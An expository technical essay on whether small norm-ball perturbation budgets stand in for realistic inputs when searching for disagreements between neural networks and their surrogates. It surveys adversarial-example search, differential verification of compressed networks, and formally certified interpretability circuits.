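# Norm-bounded perturbation budgets as a stand-in for realistic inputs

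## Norm balls, surrogates and three meanings of "realistic"

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using thousands to billions of numerical weights. Nobody can read its behaviour directly from those weights, so researchers often study a surrogate, a simpler model that people can understand, in its place. The surrogate may be a linear model, a short decision tree, a pruned copy of the network (one with most of its weights removed), or a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces some behaviour on its own. Findings about the surrogate apply to the network only where the two give the same outputs, so researchers look for inputs on which they differ. To keep this search from producing meaningless static, they often restrict it to inputs that are numerically close to real ones, assuming that such inputs are also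 realistic.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the usual way to build a surrogate, which is to feed a set of inputs to the network, record its outputs, and fit a simple model to those outputs rather than to the true labels. They judge the surrogate by its fidelity (how well it matches the network), its complexity, and its coverage (the region of inputs over which the match should hold). A global surrogate covers the whole input space, while a local one covers a neighbourhood. They modelled the neighbourhood as a sphere of chosen radius around one input and drew 2,000 points at random inside it. The surrogate depended heavily on the radius. When they fitted logistic regressions, a kind of linear classifier, to a neural network on a toy data set with two features, the weight on the first feature was positive for the largest sphere and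 negative for the smaller ones.

Fidelity is normally an average, and a good average can hide large failures. A surrogate that matches a network on 99 percent of 10,000 test images still differs on 100 of them, and the average doesn't show which 100 or by how much. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how far the worst cases lie from the mean for three published circuits. One circuit belongs to GPT-2 small, an early language model, and handles sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object; the right continuation is the recipient's name. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the contribution of every connection outside it with that connection's contribution on another randomly chosen sentence of the same type. They compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,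 which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different.

Over a million pairs of sentences, the mean divergence between the circuit and the full model was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They paired sentences more freely than the original data set did, which makes the test harsher. Another circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, did better. Its maximum was 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases the circuit and model had the same top prediction. All of these were ordinary sentences for the task, so the first circuit failed without anyone altering an input.

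Drawing more samples helps up to a point. By their formula, 31,236 independent samples are enough to upper-bound the 99.9th percentile of the divergence with 99.9 percent confidence, but the bound gives no information about the remaining one input in a thousand.

### Norms, balls and budgets

A disagreement search replaces random drawing with optimisation. Write f for the network, g for the surrogate, x for a real data point, and d for a perturbation, the change that the search adds to x. Let D measure how far apart two outputs lie, for instance the absolute difference between two scores. The search tries to

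maximise D(f(x + d), g(x + d)) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change d. All the inputs x + d that satisfy the condition form a norm ball around x, and its radius ε is the budget.

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, generalized this kind of search. They look for the largest difference between a model under assessment and a trusted reference model over a "certification set" of inputs. For tables with few columns, that set can be the entire input space. For images and other high-dimensional data, they suggest a union of norm balls around data points, because realistic inputs occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the space, the data manifold. A radius of zero reduces the search to an ordinary test on the data points, while an unlimited radius extends it to the whole input space.

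Wei and colleagues do not treat a large deviation as a safety risk in itself, since two models may differ for good reasons. In one of their mortgage examples, the reference model gave a broad group of applicants the same 0.652 probability of approval, while a newer model gave much lower probabilities to those with high debts and low incomes. A domain expert can use the deviation to find cases to examine, and might well prefer the newer model here.

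The size of a perturbation depends on the norm. For a perturbation with values d₁ to dₙ, the L-p norm is (|d₁|ᵖ + … + |dₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three versions in wide use:

- L0 counts the values that change, however much each one changes. The formula does not cover p = 0, so this is a norm only by courtesy. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so that a change to any of a pixel's three colour values counts once.
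- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

They put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Other papers count in 255ths, the steps of an 8-bit image, so a budget of "8" in one paper is 8/255, or 0.031, in another. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values and one of 224 × 224 has 150,528. Simple changes to such images come out very differently in the three norms:

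| Change | L0 (values changed) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value by 8/255, 32 × 32 image | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value by 8/255, 224 × 224 image | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

Changing every value in an image by the full L-infinity budget ε leads to a corner of the ball, and no point in the ball is farther from the centre in L2 distance. For an image with n values, that distance is ε√n, so the same L-infinity budget permits a larger L2 distance in a larger image.

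The L2 budgets used in practice are much smaller than the distance to those corners. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) lists an L-infinity budget of 8 and an L2 budget of 120, both in 255ths. The L2 budget is 0.47 on the 0–1 scale, close to the round value of 0.5, while the corners of the L-infinity ball are at an L2 distance of 443/255. Even so, neither ball contains the other. An L2 budget of 0.5 changes each value by only 2.3/255 when spread evenly over the image, but it can also change a single value by half the brightness range, which is sixteen times what an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits.

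### Projected gradient ascent

Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so most searches increase the disagreement step by step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this kind of search to maximise the error of a single network and find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered within a budget so that a model gets them wrong. The procedure below maximises the disagreement D instead of the error.

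1. Pick a random perturbation inside the ball. Starting at x itself can fail: if f and g agree exactly there and D is the squared difference, the gradient is zero and gives no direction.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the input, working backwards through both f and g. For each value of the input, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it increases the disagreement.
3. Take a step of size α uphill. Under L-infinity, every value moves by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under L2, the whole input moves a distance α along the gradient.
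4. If the step has left the ball, project back onto it. Under L-infinity, cut each value of d to the range from −ε to ε. Under L2, shrink d until its length is ε.
5. Clip x + d to the valid pixel range, an option that the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes for a related one-step attack. Clipping only moves values back towards x, so the input stays in the ball.
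6. Repeat from the gradient onwards for a fixed number of steps, keep the largest disagreement, and restart from a new random perturbation.

The search settings need some care because a short search can miss failures. Mądry and colleagues tested robust networks, which are trained on worst-case perturbations within a budget so that their output changes little inside the ball. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2 within a budget of 8, and used 20 steps for their hardest test. Their MNIST network kept 93.2 percent accuracy against 40 steps from one start, but 89.3 percent against 100 steps with 20 restarts, which found failures the shorter search had missed.

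They also ran the climb from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final error values clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient methods would do little better. It is evidence about the error of one network, however, and the difference between a network and a surrogate may have a rougher surface. For some surrogates the method fails outright. A decision tree gives a constant output within each of its regions, so it contributes no gradient at all, and researchers need a different search. (For a pair of single trees, Wei and colleagues compute the largest deviation exactly.)

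The largest disagreement the search finds between the surrogate and the network is a lower bound on the largest disagreement in the ball. If the search finds none, the two may still disagree somewhere in the ball. Showing that they match requires a proof-based search, which covers every point in the ball and is much harder.

A linear example shows that the choice of norm can determine whether a search detects a faulty surrogate. Suppose that f and g agree at x, and that inside the ball the difference f − g is linear in the input, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Under an L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The disagreement is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their L1 norm), or 8/255 × 30.72 = 0.96. Under an L2 budget of ε = 0.5, the worst perturbation points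 along the weight vector, and the disagreement is ε times the L2 norm of the weights, or 0.5 × 0.554 = 0.28. If a gap of 0.5 is needed to reverse a decision, only the L-infinity search detects the fault.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this sum to explain why small changes can mislead a classifier. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output can change by up to εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single value changes by more than ε. On a 224 × 224 image, weights of 0.01 would allow a disagreement of up to 47 at ε = 8/255. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Moving each of the 3,072 values up or down by 8/255 with equal probability typically changes f − g by about 0.017, or 1/55 of the worst case.

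The search finds what sampling would almost never find, by choosing thousands of small changes to match the two models' weights. If the changes fit within the pixel range, the answer is 0.96 for any picture x, and the calculation uses no information about what real images look like.

### Where the usual budgets came from

Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for the L-infinity norm on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently when no value differs by more than that. This argument supports budgets up to about 1/255. Their experiments used much larger budgets of 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 times that limit, and 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10. They justified the MNIST budget separately, on the grounds that each pixel amounts to ink or no ink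 and people read the altered digits without difficulty. That reasoning does not apply to photographs, where fine differences of shade matter.

Carlini and Wagner used all three norms mainly because earlier papers had. They wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, declined to say which was best, and left building a better one to future research. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. They chose the L-infinity ball as a natural notion that others had already studied, and they also called for more comprehensive notions. Their budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 became familiar reference points.

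With a per-pixel budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a black background can rise to 0.3 and a white stroke can fall to 0.7, so the stroke remains at least 0.4 brighter than the background. At 0.5 and above, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey picture, and Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary with a budget of more than 0.5 can fool any classifier. At 8/255, a perturbation can erase any edge across which the brightness differs by no more than 16/255. Experiments with human viewers are needed to determine whether people notice such changes or still name the same object.

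By 2018 the convention was established. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker starts from a point drawn from the data and may apply any perturbation up to a fixed L-p norm. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling case.

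Researchers have adopted these balls for comparing models, where they serve a different purpose. To count an adversarial example as an error, researchers need the correct label for the altered input, and they copy it from the nearby data point. If the alteration changes what the picture shows, the copied label is wrong and the apparent error may not be one. Finding a disagreement between a network and its surrogate requires no correct label, because their outputs can be compared on any input, even static. Here the ball is meant to limit the search to inputs that people care about, and nobody chose 8/255 for that purpose.

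### What "realistic" can mean

"Realistic" can mean three things. An input may be likely under the data distribution, so that the process that produced the data, such as people taking photographs, would produce such an input with non-negligible probability. It may be one that a person cannot distinguish from a real input. Or the change to the input may be label-preserving, meaning that people still give the altered input the same label as the original.

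Gilmer and colleagues draw related distinctions between the constraints on attackers. An "indistinguishable perturbation" must go unnoticed by a viewer who compares the result with the original. A "non-suspicious input" need only look real to a viewer who has no original for comparison. A "content-preserving perturbation" can be obvious, provided the subject remains recognisable. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, adopts this scheme and expresses indistinguishability in terms of a "distinguisher", a function with human-like abilities that sorts inputs into two classes. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) contrasts the usual distance-based definition of an adversarial example with a label-based one, under which x′ is adversarial if the true label is unchanged and the model's answer is wrong.

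In practice, an input can have one of these properties without the others. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream a boxing match illegally and crop or re-film the picture to evade automatic detection. Every viewer can see the alteration and still recognize the match. Conversely, a pattern of 1/255 changes that follows the signs of a model's weights is invisible to a person, but a camera would practically never produce it. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as inputs unlikely to occur naturally, so the early case for small budgets was not a claim about likelihood. Zhao (2026) similarly observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may require assumptions about an attacker that natural changes in the data do not imply.

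The relevant sense of "realistic" depends on the claim made for the surrogate. If the claim is that a circuit reproduces a language model on ordinary sentences of one task, an input that no one would write does not refute it. But an unlikely input counts against the surrogate as much as a likely one if engineers mean to rely on it where an attacker chooses the inputs. For safety purposes, Wei and colleagues admit any input that is physically or logically possible, however rare, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C.

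For each sense of "realistic", a budget could be sufficient, necessary, both or neither. It is sufficient if every input in the ball around any data point is realistic, and necessary if every realistic input lies in the ball around some data point. If the budget is sufficient, any disagreement a search finds between the surrogate and the network is on a realistic input. If a thorough search finds no disagreement, we can conclude that the surrogate matches the network on all realistic inputs only if the budget is necessary.

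Shrinking the ball makes sufficiency easier to satisfy but necessity harder. Gilmer and colleagues accept that sufficiently small L-p changes are indistinguishable from the original, so a small enough ball meets the sufficiency condition in that one sense of "realistic". But the same ball excludes an image shifted by one pixel, a change that people barely notice but that is large in any L-p norm for most images. A ball large enough to include the shifted image also includes obviously damaged images at the same distance from the original.

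Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) also note, in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, that images need not be close in an L-p norm to look alike. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls such closeness neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity. Borji adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see while changing the image only slightly in L-p norm, so a small perturbation may not preserve the label either. If "realistic" means likely under the data distribution, a norm ball of any radius above zero may contain unrealistic images, because even very faint noise can move an image off the data manifold.

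One response is to keep the search for adversarial images but replace the norm with a different measure of similarity. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), a hand-designed score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

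## Comparing a network with its compressed copy inside norm balls

Engineers often shrink a trained network so that it fits on a phone or in an aircraft's control unit. They can prune it, quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits) or distil it (train a smaller network to imitate its outputs). The compressed copy replaces the original, so a disagreement between the two can change what a machine does. Several research groups have therefore tried to prove that the two networks agree everywhere in a given region of inputs. For images, they usually use a norm ball around a data point, as others have since done for circuits.

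### Two definitions of agreement

Let f be the original network, g its copy, and X the region of inputs. The two networks are epsilon-equivalent on X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < τ for every x in X.

Papers usually write ε for the tolerance τ, hence the name. It limits the difference between outputs and has nothing to do with the budget ε, which limits the change to the input. For networks that sort inputs into classes, a more natural requirement is top-1 equivalence, which means that the same class wins:

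argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ gᵢ(x) for every x in X,

where fᵢ(x) is the score that f gives to class i.

Neither close outputs nor agreement on the top class implies the other. If f gives two classes the scores 0.51 and 0.49 while g gives them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the top class changes. If f gives 5 and 0 while g gives 9 and 0, the top class is the same, but its scores differ by 4.

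The winner's lead connects the two definitions. If no score changes by more than τ, the lead of one class over another changes by at most 2τ, since one score can fall by τ while the other rises by τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this to transfer proofs from a pruned network to the original. If the pruned network gives the right class a lead of more than 2τ everywhere in an L-infinity ball around a data point, the original also ranks that class first everywhere in the ball. The argument still depends on the bound τ, which is itself an equivalence result.

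Proving either kind of agreement is hard. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) showed that finding a violation of epsilon-equivalence in such networks is NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) showed the same for top-1 equivalence. Known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the number of neurons grows, so the published proofs concern small networks.

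### Carrying the difference from layer to layer

One way to bound a network's output with little computation is to calculate the range of each neuron, layer by layer. Doing this separately for two networks and subtracting the results doesn't give a tight bound on the difference between their outputs, even when the networks are identical.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output h₁ − h₂. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −2 and 2. An identical second network has the same range, and subtracting the two ranges puts the difference between −4 and 4, although it is zero for every input. The calculation allows one network to output 2 while the other outputs −2, because subtracting the ranges does not account for both networks receiving the same input. Analyzing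 each network more precisely on its own would not help, since −2 and 2 are already the exact limits of each output.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoid the problem by pairing each neuron h with its counterpart h′ in the copy and bounding h′ − h directly. They call this differential verification. If the two neurons feed the next layer through weights w and w′, the difference between their contributions is

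w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The first term scales the difference carried over from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference due to the changed weight. For identical networks, both terms are zero in every layer, so the final bound is zero.

Now suppose the original's first neuron is max(0, 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂) and the copy rounds both weights to 1. The two weighted sums differ by 0.1(x₂ − x₁), which is at most 0.2 in size. Replacing negative values with zero cannot increase this difference, and the second neurons are identical, so the outputs differ by at most 0.2. Computing each network's output range separately would still give a range of −4 to 4 for the difference.

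The ReLU step is more complicated in larger networks because each neuron of a pair may be always on, always off, or on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Paulsen and colleagues give a rule for each of the nine combinations. If the final bound is too loose, their tool splits the region in two along the input that seems to contribute most to the difference and repeats the analysis on each half.

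As a first test, they compared a network with itself. ReluDiff proved agreement in less than a second. ReluVal, a verifier built for single networks, ran for several hours without finishing, and another, DeepPoly, could not produce a proof. They then cut the weights of 49 networks from 32 to 16 bits. For MNIST digits, they took 100 test images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 3 of the 255 grey levels, which gave one ball per image. They tried to prove that the original and compressed networks' scores for the target class differed by less than 1 throughout each ball. Scores on these networks typically run from −10 to 10. The table shows how many of the 100 balls each tool found a proof for.

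| Hidden layers | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| 2 layers of 512 neurons | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 22 | 0 | 0 |

Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, tightened ReluDiff's bounds at the ReLU step. When a neuron may be on or off, ReluDiff often bounds the difference with two constants, its lowest and highest possible values, and so loses track of how the difference depends on the input. NeuroDiff uses sloping bounds, which preserve part of that dependence. It also gives some hidden differences their own symbols, so errors can cancel in later layers. For a small network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and a copy with rounded weights, analyzing each network separately bounds the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56, and NeuroDiff to between −1.65 and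 1.18.

Teuber and colleagues built a later tool, VeryDiff, and tested it on digit-recognition networks from which others had pruned 5 percent of the neurons. Some input regions were balls with a radius of 3 to 6 grey levels. In others, 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed. With two minutes per problem and a tolerance of 1, VeryDiff proved epsilon-equivalence in 352 of 701 cases and found a disagreement in 62. Without the difference bounds, it proved equivalence in 23.

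Proofs about a network seem harder to reuse after pruning than after quantisation. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network to check its compressed copy. This works well for quantised copies, but the search can take more computation for pruned copies because their neurons resemble the original's less closely.

For the digits, a budget of 3 grey levels is 0.012 on the 0–1 scale, about 1/25 of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Each pixel keeps almost the same shade, so every input in the ball is plausibly realistic, if "realistic" means looking like a real digit. But a proof for 100 such balls covers only 100 images and their near-copies. Another person's handwritten 7 will differ from a given 7 by far more than 3 grey levels at many pixels.

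Small norm balls are a less reliable stand-in for realistic inputs with other kinds of data. Paulsen and colleagues also tested a network that recognises human activities from 561 statistics of a phone's motion sensors, including means, medians and minimums. They let each statistic vary by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and proved agreement between the network and its compressed copy around all 100 test inputs. Changing the statistics independently can produce a combination that no recording could have, such as a minimum above the median.

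ReluDiff used more realistic regions for the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. These networks have only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Most of the regions were boxes from earlier work that describe kinds of encounter, and two aircraft could have any combination of values in such a box. ReluDiff proved that the network and its compressed copy agree within 0.05 in 123 of 142 problems. An engineer can write down a realistic region directly for five inputs, but nobody knows how to do so for the 784 pixels of a digit.

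Small perturbations can still expose serious faults. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, studied copies that run on encrypted data. The encryption scheme allows only addition, multiplication and the rotation of arrays, so engineers replace each ReLU with a polynomial. The polynomial follows the ReLU closely within an expected range, which engineers usually estimate from samples, but grows without bound outside it. Kern and colleagues searched for small perturbations that push a neuron out of its range, and corrupted the output for about 47 percent of ordinary inputs to a CIFAR-10 network. The server processes only encrypted inputs, so it cannot screen out unusual ones. To prevent these failures, they compute ranges that no permitted input can exceed and prove a bound on the difference between the copy's output and the original's.

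### The largest radius of agreement

With the tools described so far, researchers choose the radius in advance. In *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020) wrote both networks and the equivalence condition as a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues point out that this method can instead find the largest radius around a data point within which the two networks agree.

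*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) explains how to put a ReLU into such a program. Let s be a neuron's weighted sum, which lies between known limits l and u (one negative, one positive), let z be its output, and let b be a variable that must be 0 or 1. Four linear conditions determine z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·b, z ≤ s − l(1 − b).

If b is 0, the first and third conditions force z to be 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth conditions force z to equal s.

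Once every neuron of both networks is in this form and both networks receive the same x, a solver can search for the input nearest to the data point where the networks disagree. If that input is at distance r, the networks agree at every smaller distance. In the two-neuron example with rounded weights, the outputs near the data point (0.5, 0.5) differ by 0.1 times the gap between x₁ and x₂, so the difference reaches a tolerance of 0.05 when the gap is 0.5. Under the L-infinity norm, the nearest such inputs are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so r is 0.25.

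The program does not pair up neurons, so it also works for a distilled copy with different layers, to which ReluDiff does not apply. However, every neuron that can be either on or off adds a yes-or-no choice to the program. The method worked well on a pair of digit networks with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLU neurons in total. When Teuber and colleagues ran it on 306 problems with pruned ACAS Xu networks, it settled 19 within the time limit, while VeryDiff settled 303.

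Researchers who compute a maximal radius don't have to choose an arbitrary budget. However, the radius still depends on the norm, and the nearest input on which the two networks disagree may be one that no camera or scanner would produce.

This matters when engineers use the disagreements to design the copy. In *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022), a genetic algorithm proposes a number of bits for each layer. A verifier then searches an L-infinity ball for an input that the original and the quantised copy classify differently. If it finds one, the algorithm has to propose a new copy that matches the original on that input, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no more. If a counterexample is unrealistic, the copy may need extra bits to handle an input that will never occur.

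### Agreement where the original is confident

Teuber and colleagues write that balls around data points are "not necessarily a semantically useful specification", citing *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* by Geng, Le and colleagues (2023). They also want guarantees for much larger parts of the input space. Ordinary top-1 equivalence rarely holds over such large regions, because pruning almost always shifts the boundary between two classes a little, and they will include inputs that lie between the old boundary and the new one.

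Their alternative, δ-top-1 equivalence, excuses disagreements where the original network is unsure. It measures confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

For a threshold δ of at least 0.5, the copy is δ-top-1 equivalent to the original on a region if both choose the same class at every input where the original's highest confidence is at least δ, regardless of the copy's confidence.

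This definition suits differential verification because a network whose confidence in class i is at least δ scores that class above every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and 4.6 for δ = 0.99. The copy can disagree only if it eliminates this lead, and bounds on the difference between the networks can rule that out. In ordinary top-1 equivalence, the lead may be close to zero, so the slightest difference could reverse it. The difference bounds then only add running time, and VeryDiff proved slightly fewer cases with them than without them (885 against 895 on one set of digit problems).

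The formula also applies to the earlier digit results. In the 352 regions where VeryDiff proved epsilon-equivalence with a tolerance of 1, each score changes by less than 1, so the lead of one class over another changes by less than 2. The copy must therefore choose the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence in these regions is at least 89 percent.

Teuber and colleagues mainly tested the new definition on a task from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where small, fast networks could help sort sprays of particles, called jets, into five types. They trained four networks with 40 to 160 hidden neurons on 16 measurements per jet. They then made 40 compressed copies by pruning 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and training the pruned networks a little further. The test regions were boxes in which each measurement could vary by 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, and δ ranged from 0.5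 to 0.9999999.

Of the 1,600 problems, VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 and found genuine counterexamples in 1,427. The leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved agreement in 18. The original networks were right about 75 percent of the time, but 17 of the copies scored below 57 percent. Each copy had 40 problems, so those 17 account for at most 680 counterexamples. The other 747 or more came from copies whose accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the original's. Similar accuracy therefore did not guarantee agreement, even where the original was at least 50 percent confident.

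It is harder to tell how many of these counterexamples could come from a real collision. Each measurement varies independently within the box, while the measurements of a real jet depend on one another. A second experiment, with networks that distinguish two kinds of rice from seven measurements, makes the problem easier to see. Two of the measurements are the grain's area and its perimeter. A box that lets the area rise while the perimeter falls can include a grain with more area than its perimeter could enclose. (On these networks VeryDiff did better, with proofs in 347 of 1,152 problems for copies that had further training after pruning.)

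A confidence threshold removes ambiguous inputs, on which the original has low confidence, but not unrealistic ones. The scores of a ReLU network become linear far enough along any straight line, so the lead of one class usually keeps growing and the confidence approaches 1. The original can therefore have confidence near 1 on an input unlike anything in the data, and δ-top-1 equivalence then requires the copy to predict the same class.

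The threshold also exempts many realistic inputs. Suppose the jet network is well calibrated, so it is right on 75 percent of the jets to which it assigns 75 percent confidence, and so on. If it is right on 75 percent of all jets, its average confidence is also 75 percent. With five classes, the highest confidence cannot fall below 20 percent, so the network must have less than 90 percent confidence on at least a fifth of real jets. At δ = 0.9, the copy may misclassify all of these jets without violating the guarantee.

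Teuber and colleagues accept this reliance on confidence because they already trust the original network, and they suggest better calibration to remedy overconfidence. But calibration describes a network's average behaviour on inputs from the data distribution, so a well-calibrated network can still be wrong with high confidence on other inputs in the box.

*SimCert* (2026) proposes probabilistic certificates of similarity between a network and its compressed copy. These probabilities depend on a distribution over inputs, so choosing a region becomes choosing a distribution. If that distribution is uniform over an L-infinity ball, a typical sample is a real image with independent noise in every pixel.

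## Circuits certified to match a vision network near real images

A circuit is also a pruned copy of a network, but researchers make it to understand the network, not to save memory. They usually compare its behavior with the network's on a limited set of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead built circuits that provably match the network throughout norm balls around real images.

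The components can be single neurons or, in image networks, convolutional filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of an image to detect one pattern. Later layers use each component's output in their sums, so researchers who disable a component have to replace its output with some value, which they call patching. Zero-patching always uses zero, while mean-patching uses the component's average output over a set of images.

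### Agreement over a union of balls

Let f be the full network, let f_C be the same network with every component outside the circuit C patched, and let x₁ to xₖ be real images. The circuit is input-robust, for a radius ε and a tolerance δ, if

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in B(x₁, ε) ∪ … ∪ B(xₖ, ε),

where B(x, ε) is the norm ball of radius ε around x. This is epsilon-equivalence again, over a union of balls. (Here δ limits the difference between outputs. It is not the confidence threshold of δ-top-1 equivalence.)

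In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues use L-infinity balls and compare only one output, which for a classifier is the score of the correct class. The certificate therefore doesn't constrain the scores of the other classes, so a certified circuit may choose a different class from the network.

Most verifiers check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues use a siamese encoding to combine the original network and the circuit into one. They connect the network and a copy of it to one shared input, then set every component of the copy outside the circuit to zero. With ten classes, the combined network has twenty outputs, ten from the original followed by ten from the circuit. If the correct class is k, the verifier has to prove that outputs k and k + 10 differ by at most δ throughout the balls.

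The encoding works with any off-the-shelf verifier, and they chose α,β-CROWN. Unlike differential verification, the encoding gives the verifier no information about which neurons in the two halves correspond.

They find the circuit by greedy removal:

1. Start with every component in the circuit, so that it equals the network.
2. Take the next component, working from the last layer back to the first.
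3. Set it to zero and ask the verifier to prove that the smaller circuit still meets the definition, with a limit of 45 seconds of search per query.
4. If the proof succeeds, leave the component out. Otherwise put it back.
5. Stop when every component has had its turn.

Every removal comes with a proof, so the final circuit has one too, but it may still contain unnecessary components. Hadad and colleagues give a small example with an input x between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x) and h₃ = x, and the output h₁ − h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Removing h₁ or h₃ changes the output to 0, and removing h₂ changes it to 2x, so greedy removal with a tolerance of zero keeps all three, even though h₃ alone would give the right answer because h₁ and h₂ cancel.

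### Three images against three balls

The experiments use four image datasets. MNIST and CIFAR-10 appeared in earlier sections. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. TaxiNet contains runway pictures for a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes the network's task as estimating the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

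| Data | Components | Radius ε | Tolerance δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 |

The TaxiNet tolerance is the network's root-mean-square error. For each collection, Hadad and colleagues drew at least 100 batches of three test images. In the classification tasks, each batch contained correctly classified images from a single class. They built two circuits per batch, both with greedy removal and zero-patching. For the certified circuit, they made each removal only if the verifier confirmed that the tolerance held throughout all three balls. For the "sampling-based" circuit, they checked the tolerance only on the three images themselves. They then used the verifier to test whether the finished sampling-based circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the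 balls.

| Data | Sampling-based circuits that held | Mean size, sampling-based | Mean size, certified | Mean time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took about 0.3 seconds or less per circuit. The percentages leave out the 1 to 5 percent of batches in which the final test ran out of time, so 19.2 percent on MNIST means 19 circuits out of 99.

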